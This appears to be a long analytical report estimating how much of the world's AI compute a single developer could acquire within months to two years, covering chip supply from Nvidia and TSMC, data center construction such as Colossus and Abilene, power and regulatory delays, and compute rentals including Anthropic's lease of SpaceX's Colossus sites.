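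Nvidia doesn't sell its chips by auction, however. When its own costs rose in 2026, it honoured existing orders at the agreed prices and accepted a lower margin. It expects gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January, which would cost it about $4 billion on sales of $130 billion. Since Nvidia is giving up that much to avoid repricing orders, it probably won't cancel them for a buyer who offers 25% more. It does plan higher prices for fiscal 2028, and has already told customers to expect AI servers to cost over 15% more in some cases, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. But those increases apply to many customers, so they don't move any one buyer to the front of the queue.

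TSMC may be more open to premiums. According to Tom's Hardware, customers that want more than their allocation may have to pay extra, which together with other increases could raise some costs by as much as 25%. TSMC hasn't confirmed this. The premium would apply to the extra capacity, and the chip designer would pay it and still choose which developers get the chips.

Paying in advance would give a developer little advantage with Nvidia, which returned $26 billion to shareholders in the quarter ending in July and gave some large customers with good credit longer to pay. Prepayment helps more with memory makers and packagers, which have plants to finance, and Nvidia is willing to prepay them itself. A developer could do the same, paying for a packaging line or part of a memory plant in return for the output, but it would wait about a year for the packaging and longer for the memory.

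A developer could get chips much sooner by taking over another customer's order. Epoch AI notes that some of the big Blackwell orders from early 2025 fell through or slipped because the racks overheated. A customer whose building is late may also be willing to give up its place, and Nvidia would presumably rather ship to a working data center. But while chips are scarce, few customers will give up many. The largest orders belong to cloud companies, which can more easily keep the chips and rent them out.

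### Chips from other designers

A developer can also buy from Nvidia's competitors. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom and MediaTek, and Broadcom plans to sell some directly to Anthropic. Amazon has its Trainium chips, and AMD sells GPUs to anyone.

These chips come from many of the same factories. Wei told investors in October that all AI customers work with TSMC, and that TSMC still can't fully meet demand for its CoWoS packaging, although it adds a lot of capacity every year. The processors also use memory from the same three makers. As long as TSMC's lines are full, the wafers and packaging for any extra Google TPUs have to be taken from Nvidia, Apple or another customer. Google has had trouble getting enough TPUs for itself, and Epoch AI mentions an industry analyst's claim that the shortage forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities.

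Still, the split between chip designers can change. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's packaging to grow in 2027 and Nvidia's to shrink, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). The bank attributes this to demand for processors in agentic AI, which suggests that much of the gain will go to AMD's general-purpose processors and relatively little to its AI accelerators.

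The main benefit of using several kinds of chip is that the developer can ask several sellers for more at once. If Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD each let Anthropic have an extra 10% of their output, Anthropic would gain 10% of nearly all AI chip output without asking any of them for a drastic change. Only a developer whose software runs on all of these chips, as Anthropic's does, can do this. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, but a developer with its own design still has to get wafers, memory and packaging.

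Building new factories is a slower way around the problem. TSMC confirmed in October that it is discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-plant project, and is considering sites in Texas. Wei said that TSMC must operate any such plant itself, so even a customer as rich as Musk would depend on TSMC's schedule.

### Would Nvidia want one giant customer?

Nvidia has good business reasons to spread its chips among many customers. Google, Amazon and OpenAI all design chips that could replace Nvidia's. If one developer bought most of Nvidia's output, it could demand lower prices or move to its own chips later, and by then Nvidia would have driven its other customers to competitors. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang emphasized customers such as neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies, which mostly don't want to design chips. Sales to this group almost tripled from a year earlier in the quarter ending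 in October, while sales to hyperscalers grew 71%. Nvidia calls itself "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud".

Breaking contracts would also hurt Nvidia. Customers arrange land and power two or three years ahead, expecting the chips to arrive. If Nvidia sent a customer's chips to a competitor, that customer would be left with empty buildings and a strong reason to use TPUs or AMD chips in its next ones.

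The developer might also be unable to pay. Nvidia told investors in August that the leading labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. It expects about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028 to come from labs whose purchases it backs financially. Its backing includes up to $105 billion of credit support for one Ohio campus that OpenAI will use. If such labs made up half or more of its business, Nvidia's survival would depend on a few young companies, or perhaps just one.

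On the other hand, Nvidia clearly likes selling to the leading labs. It has invested nearly $50 billion in them and expects them to become the largest technology companies ever. It also secured the land, power and buildings for the Ohio campus through SoftBank's energy company, and the first 4.25 GW there will go to OpenAI. If a lab fails, Nvidia expects to move the chips to other customers. If one lab's models began to improve much faster than everyone else's, Nvidia's shares in that lab might become far more valuable.

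Nvidia's investments in the labs would have to rise a lot in value to matter, though. If they all tripled, Nvidia would make a one-time gain of $100 billion, about ten weeks of gross profit at the pace it expects for fiscal 2028. It could make far more from a developer that paid several times the normal price, but it could also raise prices for everyone and keep its other customers.

In a takeoff, other labs and cloud companies would also want more chips as soon as they saw the leader's results, and they already hold most of the orders. When an analyst asked Huang in August what would happen to demand if AI systems began to improve themselves, he said it would "inflect further". A developer that kept its progress secret might get a head start with suppliers, but a sudden request for a large part of the world's chips would be a clue to its progress.

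TSMC and the memory makers have less reason to care which developer ends up with the chips, because they sell to chip designers and will sell their output either way. But they care about losing customers. TSMC plans its factories around products that are years away, and its business with Apple, Nvidia and Amazon is worth more than a year of unusually high prices from a newcomer.

Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, so a new permanent chief executive could choose differently, but the contracts and the company's dependence on many buyers would remain. Nvidia and the other suppliers would probably give the leading developer a larger share of the supply not yet promised, without taking most of the chips away from everyone else.

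### How much output one developer could redirect

The leader will get a large share of the new chips without special treatment. If OpenAI and Anthropic split evenly what Patel expects them to take, each would get about 15% in 2026 and 20–25% in 2027. The table also includes an estimate of how much more one of them could get by paying generously and using every supplier. The percentages cover all AI chips, whether the developer buys them or a cloud company buys them for it. They are judgements based on the evidence above.

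| Period from November 2026 | Likely anyway | Extra it could redirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 3 months | 15% | up to 5% | up to 20% |
| Next 12 months | 20% | 10–15% | 30–35% |
| Next 24 months | 25% | 15–25% | 40–50% |

Almost every chip that will ship in the next three months has already left the wafer plant, and practically all of them have buyers. The developer can get only the chips that other buyers give up because of late buildings, faulty equipment or lack of money. These are probably less than 5 percent of the total.

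Over twelve months, suppliers also find some output that they haven't promised to anyone. Between August and November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. That adds about 3% to the year's sales. If Nvidia added as much in each of the next three quarters, and the other suppliers matched it, there would be roughly 10% more output to allocate. The developer might get most of that, along with a few percent from cancelled and delayed orders. Suppliers would have to break contracts on a large scale to give it much more than an extra 15% of their output.

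More supply is still available for the second year. Nvidia's supply commitments for fiscal 2029, which begins in February 2028, are less than half of those for fiscal 2028, although its sales will probably be higher. TSMC will have new packaging lines and several more 3-nanometer plants by then. A developer that started now could pay for some of that capacity and reserve its output before other customers did. The upper end of the estimate is 50% because Patel thought 70–80% was very aggressive even for two labs together.

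If the world's AI compute keeps tripling every year, a developer that starts with 12% of it and gets these totals would have about 14% after three months, 24–27% after a year and 37–46% after two years. To get from there to half, it would need either a supplier willing to give up most of its other customers or chips already running in someone else's data center.

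## Building data centers and finding power

A developer that secured a third of a year's new AI chips would still need buildings and electricity to run them. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, holds about 1.1 million H100e and has 946 MW of capacity for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. To go from 12% to half of the world's AI compute in a year, a developer would need to add 22 million H100e. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute, that would take about 19 GW, or twenty sites of the same size. If newer chips halved the power needed, the developer would still need ten such sites. Cooling and other overheads add 20–40% to the electricity needed.

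### The stages of a build

To build a data center, a company gets land and permits, arranges electricity from the grid or its own generators, and puts up the shell. It then fits the shell with cooling and electrical equipment, installs the chips and tests everything together.

| Stage | Typical time | Fastest recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Several months to over a year | Almost none, at a site that already has both |
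| Grid connection | About two years of study in some regions, then any new power lines | Almost none, at a site with spare supply |
| On-site generation | Two to four years for smaller generators, about five for large gas turbines | Under four months, with mobile turbines |
| Shell | 7–13 months | Two months for the first tents at a Meta site |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | Up to several years to buy, about five months to install | Under four months |
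| Chip installation | One to three months | A few weeks |
| Testing | Up to three months | A few weeks |

Builders seldom publish times for individual stages, so several of these figures are rough. The time for land and permits is a rule of thumb. Giga Energy estimates that a conventional build takes 12–18 months, but it sells prefabricated data centers and so has an interest in making conventional builds look slow. Epoch AI assumes about five months between a finished roof and first operation, for the interior work, racks and network. Subtracting this from Giga Energy's estimate leaves 7–13 months for the site work and the shell.

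Many stages of building a data center can overlap. A company can order transformers before the building has a roof, install generators while the walls go up, and run the first hall while it builds the next. Giga Energy starts testing the power, backup and cooling systems as each one comes online. Chips take five to ten months from order to delivery, so a company can order them during construction. But racks can't run until the hall has both cooling and power, and the slowest of these parallel jobs, usually power, sets the opening date.

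Construction has become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used satellite images to time 138 American projects due to open in 2025, about four-fifths of that year's new US capacity. The median build took five months less than in older data, and large sites took no longer than small ones. Meta set the record by putting chips into weatherproof tents while the permanent buildings' concrete was still curing. The first structures stood eight weeks after workers began clearing the land. SynMax sells this tracking data, and its medians leave out the extreme cases.

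Most announced data center projects miss their planned dates. Companies had announced nearly 600 US projects for 2026, totaling over 30 GW, but by April SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, to be ready on time. That is hard to reconcile with Dylan Patel's forecast of 30 GW of new AI compute worldwide this year, unless much of it is going into older buildings or sites outside the US. If his forecast is too high, the world's stock of AI compute is growing more slowly than he expects, and a developer has fewer new sites to compete for.

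### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

In 2024, xAI (now SpaceXAI) reportedly built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days, although others had told it to expect two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That part had 100,000 chips and needed roughly 140 MW. Epoch AI credits the site with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips (100,000 H100e) in September 2024 and 200,000 H100e the following February. By June 2026 it had 276,000 H100e and 340 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

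xAI put the cluster's new computers in a disused appliance factory, so the building already existed, although Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis, describe the cluster as "erected from scratch". xAI also brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have run turbines before it had permits for them, and xAI faces a lawsuit over the turbines in Memphis.

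For Colossus 2, the company started with another existing building and began clearing land beside it at the end of February 2025. It placed the gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. By early September it had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and the first cluster was running in October. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on satellite images and SpaceX's disclosures.

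| Date | Months after land clearing | Power for computing equipment | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 13 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 15 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 24 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

Including cooling, the site passed 1 GW sometime between April and June 2026, 13 to 15 months after work began, rather than the 12 months xAI had projected. The last step in the table depends on a third building, whose roof was half finished in June 2026. Epoch AI expects that building to open eight months later, on a site that already has turbines, crews and suppliers.

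The company moved quickly mostly by skipping stages. It used existing buildings, which avoided most of a year of construction, and ran its own turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. It also accepted legal risks that a more cautious company might have declined, and it had already ordered the chips.

Colossus 2 shows that this method works at about 1 GW in 15 months, but reaching several gigawatts by running several such projects at once would be much harder. Each project needs a large empty building near a gas pipeline, in a place where officials will approve the turbines quickly, and 1.2–1.4 GW of generators for every gigawatt of computing equipment. Diesel generators, which most data centers keep for emergencies, can't make up a shortfall. Under the Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements, and gigawatt-scale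 diesel generators could emit that much within a few hours.

Existing data centers aren't an easy substitute for empty factories either. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and needs liquid cooling. A developer could get more compute from the same electricity by replacing older AI chips at its own sites with new ones, but only once per generation of chips.

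### Starting from bare ground

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a more typical case. Crusoe, the site's developer, planned to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026, two years after it started building, with gas generators on site at first and more power from the grid later. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. In April 2026, the site was running at about 0.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). By November it had about 824 MW for computing equipment, which implies 1.0–1.15 GW for the whole site, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Abilene took well over two years to get close to its planned size, even with thousands of workers and one of the world's best-funded tenants.

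Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for other large sites to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, but the site took longer.

Schedules tend to slip at the largest sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by September 2027, but it now expects that in the second quarter of 2028. Meta once hoped to have 1 GW running at its largest site in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* By November 2026, none of the three largest operating sites on Epoch AI's list was Meta's. Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, and it reports that about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

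### Why power takes longest

Large gas turbines have the longest waiting list. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, had 116 GW of orders and reservations in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). In the same quarter it shipped 3 GW and signed up 20 GW more (Jaffe, 2026). At that rate of shipments, the backlog would last almost ten years, so delivery in 2031 assumes much higher output. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026 (dpa-AFX, *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant*, 2026). Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order.

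Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity before it reaches the computers, are also scarce. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that transformers, generators, substations and similar equipment can take years to obtain.

Connecting to the grid can take even longer if the utility has to build new power lines. Oracle's Larry Ellison said that Abilene could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but people involved in the projects told The Information that the grid could supply only eight until new lines were ready several years later. A developer can pay for such lines, but they cross other people's land and need their own approvals.

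Electricians are harder to secure in advance. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building a data center for Anthropic in upstate New York and had to compete for electricians with the builders of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic and TeraWulf asked the local union for electricians from other areas, at a higher cost. A developer could probably draw more electricians to its sites by paying much more, but they would come from other construction projects, including other companies' data centers.

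Building data centers abroad offers limited help with finding power. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW, about what US AI data centers might need by late 2027, equals roughly 5% of US power generation but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Of the countries it compares, only China has a larger grid than the US.

### Regulators in Texas and Washington

Texas attracted many of these projects with quick permits and plentiful gas, and three of Stargate's seven US sites are there. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting for grid connections. The same day, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT also stopped approving the start-up of data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental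 agency to stop issuing permits to data centers.

Only the permit freeze has clearly ended. The agency resumed work in mid-November and soon gave SpaceX an air pollution permit for a planned $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present the findings to the state's utility commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium on data centers until lawmakers write stricter rules. Projects without approval could easily wait well into 2027.

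Much of the Texas queue isn't real demand. In August it held more than 1,800 projects asking for 474 GW, five times the Texas grid's record peak. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put 66 GW in the top tier and left 302 GW out of Batch Zero. To stay in Batch Zero, a developer must control its site, show orders or delivery schedules for the equipment that takes longest to arrive, and commit $50,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. That comes to $50 million for a gigawatt, a small sum for a leading developer. The equipment rule is a bigger obstacle for a latecomer, who must have already ordered the equipment to join.

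The federal government has tried to speed up grid connections, with little effect so far. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees power transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or change them. The orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, as Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. All six have proposed new rules, but these differ by region on costs, cuts in supply and whether a project must bring its own power, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

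The largest of the six is PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have let PJM cut power to data centers that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed a single one-year study for new power plants and large users (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

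PJM says the new study is twice as fast as the current process, which implies that studies now take about two years. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first results would arrive around the end of 2028, and utilities would build any new lines after that.

PJM's new types of service could help sooner, because it has asked FERC to let them start in March 2027. One is for users who accept that PJM may interrupt their supply. Epoch AI notes that a data center willing to cut its use sharply 1–5% of the time can sometimes get power that would otherwise be unavailable. That would suit a developer that runs many research jobs, which can pause more easily than a service with paying customers.

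In an emergency, the federal government could go further. In a 2025 policy report, Anthropic proposed strategic reserves of turbines and grid components, and said the government could require grid connections for projects critical to national security. Such an order could shorten grid-connection studies and move one developer up the queue. But a turbine reserve would help only if the government had filled it before the emergency.

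### Anthropic's workarounds

Anthropic has been looking for ways around these delays since late 2025, when its executives saw that it was running out of compute. The Financial Times reported that in September 2026 it agreed to buy orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators for $3.4 billion, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. The seller, a Texas power supplier called OnePWR, had ordered the generators about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic also got the engineering and construction work needed to install them.

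Anthropic's $3.4 billion deal for gas generators cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, less than 5% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building and equipping a gigawatt of AI servers. The deal should get Anthropic its generators about two years sooner than a new customer would get them. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that they should become available only over the next two years. If the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company takes until late 2028 to arrive in full, buying orders from others can't supply several gigawatts within months.

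Anthropic has also lowered its minimum site size. It first accepted sites of 200 MW, which was less than it wanted, and later considered sites as small as 50 MW, with batteries and gas generators to supplement the grid. Small sites can use leftover capacity on existing lines, and a 50 MW site falls below the 75 MW threshold for ERCOT's pause. But a developer needs twenty 50 MW sites for each gigawatt, each with its own lease, permits and crew.

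Former cryptocurrency miners such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 already have land and grid connections, so they can open sites sooner than companies starting from nothing. They still have to construct buildings for AI chips. At the Lake Mariner site in Barker, New York, the first building opened in May 2026 with 42 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. In July, workers were still installing backup generators at the second building and rooftop coolers at the third. Anthropic has also explored converting old coal plants and factories.

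Buying equipment early saves time at any kind of site. Anthropic buys cooling systems and other parts itself so the builders can install them sooner, and it leases some data centers separately from the chips. Buildings and power cost much less than chips, so Anthropic can reserve sites first and decide on the chips later. A developer that expected a takeoff in 2028 could do the same on a larger scale, securing empty halls in 2026 and 2027. If the takeoff didn't come, it would lose the money it spent on the halls, but that would be far less than it would lose if it had bought the chips too.

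These efforts have produced fast but far from explosive growth. People with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told reporters that the company expected more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Patel expects 5 GW by the end of this year, which is well above 3.5 GW, though "more than" leaves room for a higher figure. Doubling would add at least 3.5 GW in a year, and the company's compute would more than double because chips are improving. A developer would need several times as much new power to reach half of the world's compute in a year.

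### What can open within a year

Almost all the large capacity that will open before the end of 2027 is already under construction. A large site built from scratch usually takes about two years to get near a gigawatt, and a conventional building without unusual power needs takes 12–18 months. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started. The five largest sites on its list will have 9.1 GW for computing equipment when complete, less than half of the 19 GW a developer would need for Blackwell chips. Only Colossus 2 is due for completion in 2027. Parts of the other four will open before the full sites are complete, but Amazon is building one of them for Anthropic, another is for OpenAI, and Microsoft and Meta own the other two.

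Sites that copy the Colossus method are the exceptions. If a developer started five of them today and built each as fast as Colossus 2, it would have about 2.5 GW, or 2.8 million H100e, after 13 months. That would be about 6% of the world's stock if the stock tripled to 48 million in that time. The developer would also need about 3.4 GW of generators within a year, twice as much as Anthropic bought from OnePWR, so even 2.5 GW is an optimistic figure for new sites.

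To get much more than that within a year, a developer would have to take over projects that other companies started. Some are available. About 400 of the US projects announced for 2026 will probably miss their dates, and some of their owners may have permits or equipment but no money to finish, as OnePWR did with its generators. A rich developer can finish these quickly, but money helps less when a project is waiting for a power line or a transformer.

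Most projects that will definitely open on time already have tenants. For example, five companies are building 1.43 GW of data centers for Anthropic through the neocloud Fluidstack, according to Epoch AI. A developer that wanted such a site would have to persuade the tenant to leave or share it, and the tenant would probably have already ordered chips for it.

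## Renting compute for weeks, months or years

A developer can avoid waiting for chips, buildings and power by renting machines that are already running. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, and the first capacity became available within weeks. But renting existing machines doesn't add to the world's compute, so a developer can rent only what others leave idle or agree to give up.

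### Three kinds of rental

Spot capacity is idle compute that a cloud company rents out by the hour. A customer can start using it within minutes, but the company can take it back at short notice, typically when a better-paying customer wants it. Spot capacity suits jobs that can stop and restart, such as small experiments. A large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips in one place for weeks, which the spot market rarely offers.

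Reserved capacity is a fixed set of machines that the owner sets aside for one customer, usually for a few weeks to a year. If the machines are already running, the customer can start using them within days or weeks. Short reservations tend to cost more than long ones, because the owner has to find another customer sooner. In October 2026, one owner in northwest China asked 87,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 server on a one-year lease, according to SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026). That was about 15% more than the rent in contracts of four to five years, though the contracts also differed in other ways.

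Most of the compute the leading labs have on order is under multi-year contracts, often for capacity that doesn't exist yet. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion through July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic can leave either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

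| Kind of rental | Time from signing to first use | Usual length | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Minutes | Hours to days | The owner, at short notice |
| Reserved | Days to weeks, if the machines already run | Weeks to about a year | Usually neither side |
| Multi-year take-or-pay | Several months to two years or more | Five years or more | The customer, but only if the supplier fails to deliver |

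The times for spot and reserved capacity are rules of thumb. For multi-year contracts, the wait depends on how much the supplier has already built or ordered when the customer signs. In October 2025, Google promised Anthropic well over a gigawatt by 2026, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's expanded deal with Amazon, signed in April 2026, aimed to have 1 GW of Trainium chips running by the end of the year. Google and Amazon could start quickly because they make their own chips and always have data centers under construction.

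Capacity leased from a smaller landlord is due to take longer to arrive. TeraWulf disclosed in July 2026 that it would lease about 401 MW in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for 20 years. It plans to deliver the capacity between late 2027 and early 2028, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. That wait of about a year and a half fits Anthropic's statement that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

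Some of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for may never arrive. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which quotes the amended prospectus of November 2, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as the supplier raising money or finding a site, or is subject to termination rights. For example, either side can end $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with the neocloud Lambda if Lambda can't secure its building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027, so most of the doubtful capacity was due after that.

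A developer that signs its first multi-year contract when a takeoff begins would probably get little compute from it for a year, so these contracts are more useful to a developer that signed them earlier. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that hadn't started, according to Global Data Center Hub.

### How much compute is free

Cloud companies rarely publish how much of their AI compute is idle, so rental prices are the best evidence of spare capacity. The price rises in the table come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Asianet Newsable reported them in *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The November prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

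| Nvidia chip | Rise in rent, January to early autumn 2026 | Rent per chip-hour, November 28 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35% | $2.95 |
| H200 | 160% | $6.88 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 120% | $9.52 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | – | $10.85 |

Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, because newer ones do the same work for less. But in 2026 rents rose for every generation, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had in January. This suggests that few chips were idle, because cloud companies with many idle chips would cut prices to rent them out. In June, Epoch AI similarly estimated that demand for running language models was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run them was growing three- to fourfold.

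The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and it now rents for more than twice as much. Customers are evidently paying for memory, which the H100e unit doesn't measure. A developer renting compute for long agentic tasks would find machines with enough memory even scarcer than it would expect from the H100e totals.

These prices come from a small market, though, and can change quickly. The H200's rental price rose 14.7% in the last week of November. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 on one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings. Neither price shows what a buyer of half a million chips would pay.

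There are also signs that the shortage eased in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". The EconoTimes prices only partly support this. In the last week of the month, the B300 became 5.7% cheaper, but the other three chips became more expensive.

One possible cause is pressure on Chinese customers, who are the biggest tenants of data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Nvidia hasn't confirmed the rule, which would apply only to new contracts. One Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the US.

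If so, a rich American lab might be able to rent these machines, but they wouldn't change its share much. Tencent's lease from Oracle in the region is large, at 100,000 GPUs, and even if all of them were Blackwells, they would be well under 1% of the world's AI compute.

As a rough estimate, 1–3% of the world's AI compute seems likely to be free at any time. The five largest hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and if 2% of theirs is idle, that is 1.4% of the world total. If neoclouds and other rental companies own another 12% and a tenth of it is idle, that adds 1.2%. Both idle rates are guesses, and the second is probably too high when rents are rising this quickly. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to 40 million H100e, the free compute would be 0.4–1.2 million H100e, scattered over many sites.

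A developer can also outbid other customers for compute when their leases end. Suppose customers other than the big five labs rent a quarter of the world's AI compute on three-year contracts. Then about 8% of the world's AI compute comes up for renewal each year, or 2% each quarter. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the tight market and higher rents earlier in 2026, so the two labs may already be pushing some of these customers out.

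### How Anthropic rented Colossus

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly a developer can rent a very large amount of compute. The machines were already running, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for chips or a building. It used them to double some of its customers' usage limits as soon as it announced the deal.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early May 2026 | Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 MW |
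| May and June 2026 | SpaceX handed over capacity in stages at a reduced fee, and Anthropic expanded into part of Colossus 2 |
| May 20, 2026 | SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 |
| By October 2026 | Further agreements raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| December 2026 | The two companies expect full delivery, at about $3.1 billion a month |
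| January and March 2027 | The initial periods of the two agreements end, and either side can then give 90 days' notice |
| Early April and late May 2027 | Earliest dates on which the agreements could end |

HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) gives the size of the first deal, and the first price comes from a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Colossus 1 is one of the largest AI data centers in operation, but it provided at most 300,000 H100e, less than 2% of the 16–20 million in the world at the start of the year. Renting it therefore raised Anthropic's share by less than two percentage points.

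The deal more than doubled in price between May and October, from $15 billion a year to about $37 billion at full delivery. Neither company has published how many chips the later agreements cover, but SpaceX's known machines limit the number. In June 2026, its two Memphis sites had about 1.39 million H100e and 1.29 GW, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the next building at Colossus 2 to open until February 2027. Even if Anthropic rented every chip at both sites in December, they would make up about 3.5% of a world stock of 40 million H100e. The real share is lower, because SpaceX trains its own models at Colossus 2 and rents compute to Google for a reported $920 million a month, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). The share could exceed 3.5% only if SpaceX opens new buildings early or has large sites elsewhere.

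Even if Anthropic used all 1.29 GW, it would pay about $29 million per megawatt a year, or $3.06 per H100e-hour. Dylan Patel puts the going price for compute at $10–15 million per megawatt. Anthropic is therefore probably paying at least twice the usual price, and much more if it gets only half of the machines.

Anthropic described this trade-off in its amended prospectus, without naming SpaceX. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. In a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic says short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Its compute cost rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The company attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to the short-term compute and to charges for matching its employees' donations.

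SpaceX probably rented out almost all of it. SpaceX reported $5,028 million of third-quarter revenue from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. At $3–4 per H100e-hour, $5.0 billion would rent 570,000–750,000 H100e for a quarter. That was perhaps 2–3% of the world's operating compute at the time, a little more than was likely idle.

Anthropic's compute bill rose by $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third. Two months of the original SpaceX deal would have cost at most $2.5 billion in the second quarter. If Anthropic had no other large short-term rentals that quarter, short-term compute accounted for well over half of the increase. When demand suddenly rises, a developer whose long-term orders take 12 to 18 months to arrive has almost no other way to grow.

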